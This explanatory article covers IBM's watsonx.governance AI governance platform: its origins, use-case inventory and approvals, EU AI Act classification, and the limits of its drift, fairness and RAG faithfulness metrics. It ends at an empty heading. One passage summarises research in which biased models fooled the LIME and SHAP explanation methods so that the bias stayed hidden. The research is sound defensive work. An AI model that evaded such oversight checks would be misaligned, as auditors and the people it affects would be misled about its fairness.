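# IBM watsonx.governance: a commercial platform for governing AI models

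## What watsonx.governance is and where it came from

IBM watsonx.governance is commercial software of the kind usually called an AI governance platform. Companies and public bodies use it to list the AI systems they run, record who approved each one, assess the risks and check the systems' outputs once they are in use. IBM has sold it since December 2023 as one of three products in its watsonx line, alongside watsonx.ai, a studio for building and running models, and watsonx.data, a data store. It combines tools for testing models with an older category of corporate software called GRC (governance, risk and compliance), which large firms use to track their risks, the controls they have set against them, and their legal duties.

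Most public information about the product's design comes from IBM. The fullest account is *Simplify Your AI Journey* (2025), a manual by Rangarao, Bhattacharya and other staff from IBM's engineering, sales and consulting teams. It is a good guide to what IBM intends the software to do, but much weaker evidence of how well it does it.

### The problem it addresses

In an imaginary bank, the lending department scores credit applications with a model that the bank's data scientists built five years ago. The fraud team uses a model bought from a supplier. The call centre runs a chatbot on a language model hosted by another company, and the last update to the personnel software added a CV-screening feature that nobody at the bank requested. With a few hundred such systems in place, nobody can tell a regulator which of them affect customers, who approved them, or whether they still work. Some staff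 will also be using AI tools without the bank's knowledge, a practice known in the industry as shadow AI.

Generative AI has made the bookkeeping harder, as Rangarao and colleagues explain. Teams used to train one model for one task, so a list of models was also, more or less, a list of what the bank used AI for. A foundation model (a large model that its developer has trained in advance for general use) exists before anyone at the bank has a purpose for it, and may then serve dozens of purposes. Each purpose therefore needs its own record. In watsonx.governance, that record is the use case. It covers one business purpose, such as answering customers' questions about mortgages, and staff attach models, risks and approvals to it. The inventory is the bank's full list of use cases, models and deployments.

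Many projects no longer produce a new model. Instead, a developer writes a prompt template, a reusable instruction to a language model with slots for variable input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common design for corporate chatbots, one slot takes the customer's question and another takes passages the system has fetched from the bank's documents. The model then answers from those passages. The template can fail even when the model is sound, so watsonx.governance evaluates the template as a separate asset.

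Each use case involves several roles. The use case owner, usually someone on the business side, describes the need and takes the request through approval. A developer builds the model or template, and a validator tests it against the goals in the use case. A compliance officer decides which policies apply and sets limits for the system, for example in a fairness test. IBM's manual allows one person to hold more than one role. This is practical for a small firm, but validation loses most of its value if the validator also built the system.

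The manual also responds to the complaint that governance does not scale by saying that IBM itself creates hundreds of new governed use cases every quarter. That figure shows volume, but without approval times or rejection rates, we can't tell whether the process is quick or how closely anyone reviews each case.

### Three older products

IBM assembled watsonx.governance largely from software it already had. The oldest part is OpenPages, a GRC system from a company of the same name, founded in 1996. IBM had been a business partner of the company since 2006 and completed the purchase on 21 October 2010, when OpenPages had about 200 clients, according to IBM's *OpenPages Acquisition Frequently Asked Questions* (2010). Clients used the system to test financial controls under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, manage operational risk under the Basel II banking rules and run internal audits. IBM said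 it bought the company because, after the financial crisis, most corporations still managed risk separately in finance, operations and IT.

OpenPages is now the Governance console, the part of watsonx.governance that holds questionnaires, workflows, risks and legal obligations. Some of the console's vocabulary comes from the older product. In 2025, users could log "loss events" caused by AI, and OpenPages had offered banks loss-event reporting in 2010.

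The monitoring came from a separate product, AI OpenScale, which IBM (2018) introduced on 15 October 2018 to manage AI applications wherever a company had built or ran them. IBM was therefore aiming to cover other vendors' models five years before watsonx.governance. It released AI OpenScale on 14 December. SiliconANGLE's *IBM rolls out new platform to address bias in AI decision making* (2018) reports IBM's reasoning that many businesses would not trust AI with important decisions because they could not tell whether their models were biased or how the models reached a conclusion. Under its later name, Watson OpenScale, the software detected bias and drift and explained individual decisions.

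Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy compared with a baseline. If the bank trained its credit model on salaried applicants and half of this year's applicants are self-employed, the inputs have drifted. To detect such changes, the software needs two kinds of data. Payload data are the logged inputs and outputs of the deployed model, in this case each application and its score. Feedback data are test records that include the correct answer, such as old loans that the bank knows were repaid or not. Payload data accumulate as the model runs, but someone has to supply the answers for feedback data, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was good. According to IBM's *Evaluating AI models*, the fairness and drift checks run on payload data, while the quality check needs feedback data. The bank will therefore often learn that its applicants have changed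 well before it can measure whether the scores have become less accurate.

The third part, AI Factsheets, grew out of work at IBM Research on standard documentation for AI systems. A factsheet is a structured record of facts about a model or prompt template. The software updates the factsheet as the model or template moves from development to production.

Watsonx.governance still shows signs of having been assembled from these separate products. In its current documentation, IBM tells customers that Watson OpenScale "is not available by default" and that an administrator must install it. On the *AI Factsheets* page for version 5.4.0, IBM also presents AI Factsheets as a service to install, with OpenScale and OpenPages as supplements. As of version 5.3.0, IBM no longer supports AI Factsheets on its own and has told the remaining stand-alone customers to migrate to watsonx.governance, but the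 same page still explains how to run it as a separate service. Those instructions are presumably left over, but they could mislead someone planning an installation.

### From the launch to version 2.4

IBM began to release the watsonx line on 11 July 2023 and promised the governance product for later that year, according to Futurum Group's *IBM watsonx.governance Tackles AI Risk Management* (2023). IBM formally announced the product on 14 November 2023. IBM (2023) presented it as a "nutrition label" for AI and said it would be released in early December. ITPro's *IBM’s watsonx.governance promises to build trust in generative AI* gives the release date as 5 December. The first version monitored language models for drift, harmful language and personal information, and alerted staff when a model exceeded its limits.

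The press release also offered management of models from IBM, open-source communities and "other model providers", but the product did not yet cover all of these. According to Futurum Group's *IBM watsonx.governance Set for General Availability in December*, IBM planned to extend governance to any vendor's models, in the cloud or on a customer's own premises, in the first quarter of 2024.

IBM released version 2.0 in June 2024. Stauber (2024), IBM's director of product management, writes in *watsonx.governance 2.0 is here!* that the software could already monitor other vendors' models and could now do so both during development and in production. Factsheets and dashboards would update automatically for models on Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure or ChatGPT. The release also added measures for RAG and a questionnaire on the EU AI Act. *Relase 2.0 is here! What's new and changed in watsonx.governance*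 (Plowden, 2024) notes that version 2.0 installs on version 5.0.0 of Cloud Pak for Data, IBM's platform for data software. IBM's documentation therefore uses two series of version numbers, one starting with 2 and one with 5.

On 11 December 2024, IBM (2024) announced version 2.1, which added guardrails, checks that can block or mask an input or output while the system is running. It also added a connection to SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, to send SageMaker's model records to the console. IBM described this connection as planned for that month and, a few lines later, as currently available. IBM also said it had completed an integration with Guardium AI Security, its product for protecting AI models and data.

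Six months later, on 18 June 2025, IBM (2025) announced an enhancement of the existing link between Guardium and watsonx.governance, which it called "the first unified solution" for the security and governance risks of AI. Through a collaboration with the company AllTrue.ai, Guardium could now find unregistered AI in cloud accounts, code repositories and embedded systems, and then start an approval workflow in watsonx.governance. The imaginary bank could use this to deal with shadow AI. Guardium had also gained simulated attacks on AI systems and custom security policies, which IBM planned to integrate with watsonx.governance later in 2025.

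IBM also introduced the platform's first features for AI agents in June 2025. Agents are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps with other software. Developers could build evaluation points into an agent from the day of the announcement. IBM expected to release audit trails, a risk assessment for new agents and a catalogue of agents' tools on 27 June. The cloud version added monitoring for agents from watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's product for building and managing them, on 12 December 2025, according to IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service*.

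Version 2.4 is the latest release with a public date. According to Leblanc (2026), in *watsonx.governance 2.4*, IBM announced it on 9 June 2026 and planned to release the installable software on 17 June and the cloud versions the week after. By then IBM was selling the product as a combination of AI governance and GRC. In *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, Ashoori and Byrd (2026), who work on the product's engineering and marketing, list further features that were still planned in June 2026: a "Governance Graph" to bring AI inventories and the links between assets into one place, scanning for new regulation, and agents that help to register use cases.

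IBM has meanwhile put some of the governing work into another product, watsonx Orchestrate. On 27 October 2026, *IBM watsonx Orchestrate advances enterprise AI agent management with new capabilities* (Livingston, 2026) introduced a gateway that discovers agents and models on Amazon, Microsoft and Google platforms and applies controls to them. It also introduced a catalogue that shows risk signals and compliance information for selected agents. A customer would expect to buy watsonx.governance for discovery, evaluation and compliance data. A bank whose AI consists mainly of agents now has to decide which product should hold the authoritative record.

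### How the parts connect

In the process that Rangarao and colleagues describe, the mortgage chatbot's owner would open a use case in the Governance console, state its purpose and answer questions about risk. Legal, security, finance and other departments would add their views, and the bank would approve or reject the project before anyone built anything.

After approval, a developer writes and tests the prompt template, and the software copies the technical details and test results into the factsheet. A validator repeats the tests in a separate environment, using data that resembles real traffic. A risk reviewer reads the results and decides whether the chatbot may go live. An engineer then deploys it and turns on the monitors.

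The monitors score the live system on a schedule. By default, they check quality and fairness hourly and drift daily for models that respond to requests one at a time. For models that process records in batches, they check quality and fairness weekly. Every metric has a threshold, the limit at which a score counts as a violation. The scores go back to the console, and a violation can alert the use case owner or the risk reviewer, who investigates and may file a change request. The request goes through its own approval and may lead to a new version of the chatbot or a different system.

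watsonx.governance organises its records in a hierarchy. A use case contains models, a model has deployments, and each metric has a series of values over time. This lets a bank see that one model serves five departments and rate its risk accordingly. The use case also synchronises the monitoring side, which came from OpenScale, with the inventory, which came from OpenPages, so a change in one appears in the other.

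An alert in this loop goes to a person, and the chatbot keeps answering customers until that person acts. The guardrails, which work separately from the scheduled checks, are meant to block bad answers immediately.

### Cloud, on-premises and other companies' models

Customers can rent watsonx.governance as a cloud service on IBM Cloud or Amazon's cloud, or install it in their own data centre or their own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. A bank that may not send customer records to an outside service would install it. The two forms do not always have the same features, so whether a feature is available depends on the date and the form of deployment. IBM scheduled Evaluation Studio, a tool for comparing AI assets side by side, for the cloud service in late 2024, whereas version 2.4 was due first as installable software.

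Customers don't have to move their models to IBM's platform to use watsonx.governance. After the release of version 2.0, Stauber wrote that "it no longer matters where you are building or deploying your AI". For a language model hosted by another company, the developer creates what IBM calls a detached prompt template, which lets watsonx.governance evaluate the prompt without running the model. IBM also offers integrations with Amazon SageMaker and Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure.

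That may be right for calculating metrics, but the work involved depends on where the model runs. When a model runs on watsonx.ai, the platform can log the payload data automatically. For models elsewhere, the customer has to arrange the supply, and IBM tells users that they must keep sending transactions to get accurate results. Engineers at the bank would therefore have to build and maintain that feed for the call centre's chatbot, because the monitors can score only the traffic they receive.

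## What the documentation shows about records, risk assessment and legal compliance

The bank has to record and approve what it wants to build before the monitors have any traffic to score. Suppose that in December 2026 the lending department asks to replace its five-year-old credit model with one that the bank's own data scientists will train on past loans. IBM's public documentation is detailed enough to follow that request from the first form to the final approval. It can show that a function exists, but not that people fill in the forms truthfully, and most of the process depends on their answers.

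### Requesting the model

The lending manager opens a new use case in the Governance console, enters a name, description, purpose and owner, and picks the part of the bank the record belongs to. Under IBM's May 2025 instructions, the owner then marks the use case as AI, chooses the departments that must review it and states whether it uses foundation models, which the credit model does not. The owner can also link the use case to laws and business processes, but both links are optional.

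Users set the risk level by hand. IBM's *Creating and managing AI use cases* advises them to follow their organisation's policies, for example by choosing "High" for a model that processes sensitive personal data. The console also calculates a risk tier for each model from a scorecard, and the EU AI Act assessment has its own "High" category. These ratings measure different things, but someone skimming a dashboard could easily confuse them.

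### Finding the risks

The product comes with three risk questionnaires, according to IBM's *Solution components in Governance console*. The model questionnaire is for approving a new foundation model. The use case questionnaire covers the business purpose. Staff complete the combined questionnaire during development to assess a particular model in a particular use. It is needed because a language model that summarises meetings well enough may be a poor choice for explaining loan refusals to applicants.

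For the credit model, the lending manager would complete the use case questionnaire before approval, and the team would complete the combined one later. The model questionnaire is part of the approval process for foundation models, so by default nobody would fill it in for a model the bank trained itself. The bank can instead use the scorecard, which turns answers about the model into a score, and the score into a tier.

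The questionnaires draw on IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that gives each risk a description, a category and, where possible, links to published examples. Rangarao and colleagues explain that if-then rules connect the answers to the risks. For instance, if the lending manager answers that the system will make decisions about individuals, a rule might add the risk of biased decisions. Customers can also add their own risks.

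Rules like these are easy to check because an auditor can trace why a risk is on the list. But the person answering the questions usually wants the project to go ahead, and may not know enough about the model. If the lending manager doesn't realise that the model uses postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, their answers may not trigger the relevant rule. Reviewers who notice the missing risk can add it.

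Each risk goes to an owner, who estimates how serious and how likely it is and describes how the bank will reduce it. The use case can't move on until every risk is either approved or marked "Not applicable", according to IBM's *Completing a risk assessment*. In IBM's *watsonx.governance Model Risk Governance (MRG) workflows*, the software marks a risk as approved when its owner has finished assessing it, so a credit model's approved risks could still be severe.

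### Who approves it

The request then goes to the departments that the owner selected, and all of them must approve it before the software marks it "Approved for development". If the owner leaves out the legal department, its approval isn't required. A bank can prevent this by fixing the list of reviewers in a template or a custom workflow, which Rangarao and colleagues describe as an option.

Approval changes the status of a record, and IBM doesn't describe it as technically blocking a data scientist who has already started work. In the Amazon version, IBM says, approval also creates a group in SageMaker's model registry, and development begins after that.

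Once the data scientists have built the model, a validator tests it and an AI committee decides whether to deploy it. A validator who finds a problem can file a "challenge", which records the objection and the reply. After deployment, an administrator can ask the model's owner to confirm, usually every quarter or year, that the record is still accurate.

IBM supports this division of work with ready-made sets of permissions. Model developers and owners can't edit review records, and risk managers can't delete the records they oversee. Validators, however, can edit the use case and the model's record as well as their own review. Administrators can have full rights, and customers can change any of the workflows. Outsiders therefore can't infer much about which approvals a bank requires from its use of watsonx.governance.

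### What goes into the factsheet

The software records much of the technical information in a factsheet automatically, while people add most of the context, either in the factsheet or in the use case it belongs to. IBM lists the contents of a factsheet, which differ somewhat between prompt templates and trained models.

| What the software captures | What people enter |
|---|---|
| Model name, type and input fields | Purpose and description of the use case |
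| Training data source, for some models | Owner, reviewing departments and risk level |
| Prompt text, variables and settings | Answers to risk and legal questionnaires |
| Deployment name and identifier | Attached files and links to supporting documents |
| Latest quality, fairness and drift results | Test records with the correct answers |
| Number of requests and response times | Approvals, objections and comments |

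IBM's *Tracking models with AI Factsheets*, which covers the older version 4.7, adds that the software records an event whenever someone creates, updates, tests or evaluates a registered model. In a notebook, an interactive document for writing and running code, the software captures facts only after the data scientist starts IBM's software library. Anything they tried earlier is missing unless they add it themselves.

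The factsheet also keeps only the latest result in each category. If the validator finds in March that the credit model is unfair to women, and an evaluation in production in April shows no problem, the April result replaces the March one. The bank can still keep the history, since the console can store a metric's values over time and staff can export a factsheet as a report. It should do so because a regulator may want to know what the bank knew on the day it approved the model.

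*FactSheets* (Arnold et al., 2019), the IBM Research paper behind these records, proposed that suppliers of AI services publish standard information about a service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. The proposal was modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020) described a method that Richards and colleagues had used to produce the records for nearly two dozen models. This shows that the method is workable, although the people who designed it also ran the trial.

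Hind and colleagues interviewed developers and ran two exercises in writing such documents for *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2020). They found that accurate and useful records were difficult to produce, and recommended making the facts easier to collect. Automatic capture is a sensible response.

The FactSheets research also raised the question of whether anyone can trust a supplier's self-reported facts without an outside check. Automation makes it harder to mistype or quietly improve a fairness score, but the score can still mislead if the bank's test data leave out the applicants the model treats worst.

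### Classifying the model under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for AI uses that carry more risk. IBM's *Completing an applicability assessment* describes a questionnaire in watsonx.governance that sorts each use case into one of four categories, "Prohibited, High, Limited, Minimal". Rangarao and colleagues list a fifth outcome, out of scope. The result appears in a field of the use case record.

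If the bank lends to people in the EU, the credit model should be classified as high risk. Annex III of the Act lists systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud, so the bank's fraud model falls outside that entry. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people. The credit model can't qualify for this exemption because scoring someone's likelihood of repaying a loan is profiling.

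An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for duties on high-risk systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Duties for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules now start on 2 August 2028. The bank therefore has no high-risk duties under the Act in December 2026 for its credit model, old or new.

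The bank may not have these duties in 2028 either. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later. The same is true of systems that a company has put into service for its own use. If the bank launches the new credit model in the summer of 2027, the duties will start only when it substantially modifies the model. In watsonx.governance, such a change would go through a change request, where staff decide whether it is "material". The bank would have to make sure that staff apply the Act's test as well as its own.

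Other parts of the Act already apply. Its first prohibitions and the rules on AI literacy took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). Since 2 August 2026, users must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, a rule that affects the mortgage chatbot. Bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, followed on 2 December 2026. IBM last updated its public instructions for the assessment in May 2025, more than a year before the amendment, so a customer should check which version of the law the installed questionnaire follows.

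In the default process, the use case owner can also skip the assessment. Rangarao and colleagues describe the risk questionnaire as compulsory at this stage and the EU AI Act questionnaire as optional. This is hard to reconcile with IBM's (2024) statement that the product "ensures that AI systems conform to AI regulation". Even a completed questionnaire only classifies the use case. For a high-risk system, the responsible company must still manage the risks, write the technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider carry out that check itself, so the FactSheets researchers' question about self-reported facts applies too.

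### Providers, deployers and general-purpose models

A company's duties also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The bank is both provider and deployer of its credit model, but only a deployer of the CV-screening feature that came with its personnel software. Providers of high-risk systems must document them and complete conformity assessments. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, and those that use AI for credit scoring must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

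IBM's instructions for the applicability assessment don't mention either role or print the questions, so a prospective customer can't tell from them whether the questionnaire separates the two. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, run by the Future of Life Institute, has a free questionnaire that does. The first question in its *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) is what kind of entity the organisation is, with six possible answers. An organisation with several roles must complete the questionnaire once for each, so the bank would go through it twice for the credit model. The site's maintainers added a question on the fundamental rights assessment in April 2025, according to the change log of its *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*.

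The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the chatbot. They apply to the company that provides the model, whatever its customers do with it, so the four risk categories for use cases don't cover them. Rangarao and colleagues write that users of foundation models have no specific obligations beyond those for the systems they build. That is a fair summary for a bank that uses a model as supplied, but a company that modifies a model heavily enough can become a provider itself.

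The product covers these models in its approval process for foundation models, which has stages for legal, ethical and financial review. The bank's lawyers could use the legal stage to check the supplier's licence and plans for complying with the Act. IBM's description of the process doesn't include a checklist of the provider's duties.

### Linking legal duties to controls and evidence

To turn a category into compliance work, the bank has to break the law into tasks. The console records each law or standard as a mandate, which staff can divide into sub-mandates. Each contains requirements, the specific things the bank must do. The console records the bank's own rules as policies, and the safeguards it uses to carry them out as controls.

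For example, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The bank might record this as a requirement, adopt a policy that no applicant is refused by software alone, and set up a control that has a loan officer review every proposed refusal. A sample of reviewed cases would be the evidence. If the law changes, the compliance team can follow the links to find the affected use cases.

The links show only that someone has connected a control to a requirement. A lawyer has to judge whether the control is adequate, and an auditor has to look at actual cases to find out whether the loan officer reads the file before confirming the refusal. The regulatory tools are one of several "solutions" for the console, and IBM notes that a customer's installation may include only some of these solutions.

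IBM sells an add-on called Compliance Accelerators, which provides ready-made content so that customers don't have to spend time entering laws by hand. In June 2025, IBM said the add-on included the EU AI Act, the US Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guidance on managing model risk, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. For a bank, SR 11-7 may be as useful as the AI Act, because it covers ordinary credit models as well as newer AI.

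Some of this material comes from Credo AI, which sells its own governance platform. Credo AI (2025) announced in April 2025 that IBM would sell its "Policy Packs" under the Compliance Accelerators name. Customers should therefore ask who updates the content and how quickly. The amount of content is unclear. IBM's June 2025 announcement mentions 12 frameworks, but that number describes compliance checks through the link with Guardium. IBM's current product page advertises "one of the industry's largest" collections of regulatory and risk content without giving a number.

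A newer partnership is meant to help customers keep up with changes in the law. On 16 September 2026, Global Custodian's *CUBE, IBM partner on AI regulatory monitoring* reported that IBM would embed information from CUBE, a company that tracks regulation, in watsonx.governance, but gave no release date. IBM is not CUBE's only partner, since CUBE had launched a connection to ServiceNow's risk management software in April, according to Financial IT's *CUBE Launches End-to-End Integration With ServiceNow to Transform Regulatory Change* (2026).

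### Planned features and shadow AI

IBM's user documentation covers the use case records, questionnaires, workflows and factsheets, and IBM has sold the accelerators since 2025. The status of the newest features is less certain. In June 2026, Ashoori and Byrd still listed the Governance Graph and the AI assistants that help to register use cases as planned, but IBM's undated product page now advertises both. At least some of this has therefore probably shipped, though the page gives no version numbers or release dates.

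*AI Governance Controls Embedded by IBM, Google, Credo AI* (Blake, 2026) describes a late-2026 update with wider discovery of AI systems, a link to IBM's coding tool Bob and the use of AI to assess compliance evidence. It is a short trade article that names no version, so a buyer should ask IBM to demonstrate these features. The assessment of evidence needs the closest look, because if AI also helps to fill in the use case, the bank will need to decide where a person checks the result.

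Shadow AI is a more basic problem, because none of these forms can cover a system that nobody has registered. The console has a "Discovered AI" library where staff can keep records of unapproved systems until someone takes responsibility for them. The library only stores these records, and under the arrangement IBM announced in June 2025, Guardium searches for the systems. IBM's product page now lists shadow AI detection under watsonx.governance but doesn't specify whether customers still need Guardium for it. An employee who pastes loan applications into a public chatbot on a personal phone would leave no trace in the cloud accounts, code repositories and embedded systems that Guardium searches.

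## What formulas and experiments show about its monitoring

watsonx.governance can calculate dozens of scores for the systems the bank has registered. Most are standard measures that anyone can work out by hand, so even someone without access to the software can tell much of what they would catch or miss.

### Drift in the credit model

Suppose half the applicants in the credit model's training data had low incomes, 30% had middle incomes and 20% had high ones. This year the bank is attracting richer customers.

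| Income band | Training data | This year | Difference | Overlap (smaller share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

IBM's *Drift v2 evaluations* gives three formulas for the size of such a change. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.20. The second formula subtracts the overlap from 1, which always gives the same result for simple categories like these. Jensen-Shannon distance compares both sets of shares with their average, here 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. For each set, it multiplies every share p by log₂(p/m), where m is the average share for that band, and adds up the results. The two sums are 0.044 and 0.042, and the distance is the square root of their mean, about 0.21.

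The bank can't tell from these numbers whether the model has got worse, since richer applicants may be easier to score. According to IBM's *Configuring drift v2 evaluations*, customers must also set each drift threshold themselves, between 0 and 1. Here, a threshold of 0.15 would trigger an alert, but one of 0.25 would not.

Model quality drift estimates how much the accuracy of the bank's credit model has dropped since training, without waiting for repayment records. The software builds a second model that predicts, from each application and the credit model's output, whether the credit model was correct. If the credit model was correct on 90% of its training data and the second model predicts that it was correct on 84% of this month's applications, the estimated drop is 0.06.

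That estimate has two weaknesses. The 90% may be too high from the start, because models usually do better on the data they learned from. The second model also learned from past mistakes, so it may miss new ones. If a recession makes formerly safe borrowers default, their applications may look the same as before, and the estimate could stay at 90% while real accuracy falls.

IBM's researchers have studied how far to trust such estimates. In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (2021), Elder, Arnold and colleagues trained another model to put a margin of error around predicted accuracy, and reported that it did substantially better than competing methods across many kinds of drift. But this was a research method, and the monitor's documented formula produces only a single figure. An estimate of 84% should worry the bank less if the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere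 from 78% to 90% than if the margin is narrow.

For language models, the software can measure embedding drift. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. IBM's *Embedding drift evaluation metric* describes processing embeddings from the baseline period with an auto-encoder, a small network that normally learns to compress and reconstruct data. The software calculates distances for those records and sets a cut-off from their distribution. A later record beyond the cut-off counts as an outlier, and the score is the percentage of outliers. If 40 of 1,000 questions to the mortgage chatbot concern a new type of loan, they might produce a score of 4%, even if the chatbot answers all of them correctly.

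### Fairness ratios and explanations

Disparate impact compares how often two groups get a favourable outcome. If the credit model approves 60 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a guideline from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. If the model approved 6 of 100 women and 8 of 100 men, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be 2 percentage points instead of 20.

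In *Risky Analysis* (2023), the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, criticised governance tools that apply this rule outside the setting it was written for. It reviewed 18 AI governance tools, mostly from governments and international bodies, and found that more than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or used methods it considered faulty. It did not test watsonx.governance, but the criticism is relevant to any bank that adopts 0.8 as its limit because the number is familiar. IBM offers alternatives, and its *Evaluation metrics* lists ten fairness measures, including the plain difference in approval rates. The bank still has to choose among them, and several can't be calculated without the correct answers, which a lender gets late.

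The World Privacy Forum also objected to SHAP and LIME, two popular methods of explaining a model's decisions that IBM offers. LIME makes small changes to an applicant's data, records how the score changes and fits a simpler model to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and a typical score and assigns part of it to each input, such as income or existing debt. Both methods approximate what the model does, and they can mislead when inputs are closely related, because they may test combinations that no real applicant would have.

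Someone could also exploit this deliberately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes discriminatory models that showed no bias on the artificial data these methods generate, so the explanations hid the discrimination. The bank's data scientists are unlikely to do that, and the methods are still useful for finding mistakes, such as a model that relies on an account number. But a SHAP chart in a factsheet is weak evidence that a refusal was fair. IBM's third option, the contrastive explanation, is probably more useful to a refused applicant because it looks for changes to the inputs that would alter the result.

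### Scores for the chatbot

The mortgage chatbot needs different measures. Context relevance measures whether the passages retrieved by the search bear on the customer's question. Faithfulness measures how far those passages support the answer, and answer relevance measures how well the answer addresses the question. *ragR* (2026), which describes evaluation software for the R programming language, explains that using several such scores together helps to separate failures of retrieval from failures of generation. If context relevance is low, the bank should check its document search before the language model.

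Two further scores cover safety. One is the share of text that contains personal data, which the software finds with IBM's own language-processing model. The other is the share that contains hate, abuse or profanity. According to IBM's *Generative AI quality evaluations*, updated in November 2024, both have an upper limit of 0, so any detection is a violation. A chatbot that greets customers by name could therefore violate the personal-data limit with each greeting.

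### Four ways to calculate faithfulness

IBM's Python library for running these evaluations has four methods for measuring faithfulness. IBM's *Faithfulness Metric* lists "token_k_precision" as the default, with a lower limit of 0.7. The name matches K-Precision, which *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) defines as the proportion of tokens (words or parts of words) in the response that appear in the source text.

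Under that definition, a false answer can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the bank's document contains the sentence "The fee is not refundable after 30 days", and the chatbot answers, "The fee is refundable after 30 days". All seven words of the answer appear in the source, so it scores 7/7, or 1.0, and passes. A correct paraphrase, "Customers cannot reclaim this charge once thirty days have passed", shares only "days" with the source, so it scores 1/10, or 0.1, and fails. These scores are calculated from the definition, not measured with IBM's software, which may process the words before comparing them.

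Longer passages make the problem worse because they contain more words for an answer to match. An answer could combine the name of one mortgage with the interest rate of another and still get the highest score.

The second method compares embeddings from a small language model. It should score the paraphrase as similar, since "reclaim this charge" and "refundable" have related meanings. It may not be much better than the first at detecting the missing "not", because sentences that differ by one word often have similar embeddings.

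The third option, LLM-as-a-judge, uses another language model to score the answer. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a common way to do this. One step splits the answer into elementary statements, the next checks each statement against the source, and the score is the fraction that pass. A good judge should catch the refund error, but this method costs more to run than counting words, and the result depends on which model the bank chooses.

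The fourth option is Granite Guardian, IBM's family of models for detecting harmful text and unsupported answers. Padhi, Nagireddy, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM reported in *Granite Guardian* (2024) that it scored 0.871 on benchmarks for harmful content and 0.854 on benchmarks for unsupported answers in RAG. Each score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen bad example as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores are good for a general detector, but IBM has released newer versions, and the scores don't show how many of the bank's mortgage answers the model would wrongly flag at a particular threshold.

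A faithfulness score on a dashboard could come from any of these methods, or from another. In the documentation for version 2.2, IBM's *Evaluation metrics* describes scoring answer quality with small models that IBM has trained for the purpose, or with judges. A score of 0.8 could therefore mean different things in two departments, so the bank should record the method and the model with each score.

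### How well the scores match human judgement

The 2023 paper that defines K-Precision gives some support for IBM's default. It compared several automatic measures with human analysis of 1,800 model responses, and K-Precision agreed with the human ratings better than any other word-matching measure. GPT-4 as a judge agreed best, but the paper describes it as expensive and prone to systematic bias. Word matching is therefore a reasonable, cheap way to track an average over thousands of answers, but a poor way to decide whether a single answer, such as one about a fee, is true.

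Newer experiments have found problems with the idea of faithfulness as well as with ways of calculating it. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, which treats an answer as faithful if nothing in it contradicts the source. Systems that searched for documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while a version that received no documents scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. IBM's word-matching method would give the opposite result, since no word can match an empty source. But the bank could have the same problem if it chose a judge that uses a definition similar to DeepEval's.

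*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* identifies a related weakness in measures that check only the claims a model makes: a model can get a nearly perfect score by saying almost nothing. In an experiment on Formula 1 data, for which the full set of relevant facts was known, models that made few false claims often left out many of the facts. The bank's chatbot could similarly give the correct interest rate but leave out the penalty for early repayment. IBM's separate measure of unsuccessful requests counts questions the chatbot fails to answer, which would help detect outright refusals but not partial answers.

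Faithfulness scores also depend on the test questions. In *MTRAG* (2025), IBM researchers scored language models on conversations with two faithfulness measures, a model judge and a variant of K-Precision. The models scored higher on both measures when the conversations were synthetic than when people had created them. If the bank's validator generates the test questions with AI to save time, the chatbot will probably look more faithful than it is with real customers.

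A judge can also be inconsistent. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026) tested for this by having the same judge re-evaluate a subset of 300 items, including once after eleven weeks. It also reports agreement statistics that correct for chance, which is important when most answers are good. If two judges each pass 95% of answers at random, they will agree about 90% of the time.

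All these experiments test components. A test of the whole product would put known errors into a working chatbot, count how many produced an alert, count the false alarms, and measure how long it took someone to act. A bank could run that test itself before launch.

### Limits that never raise an alarm

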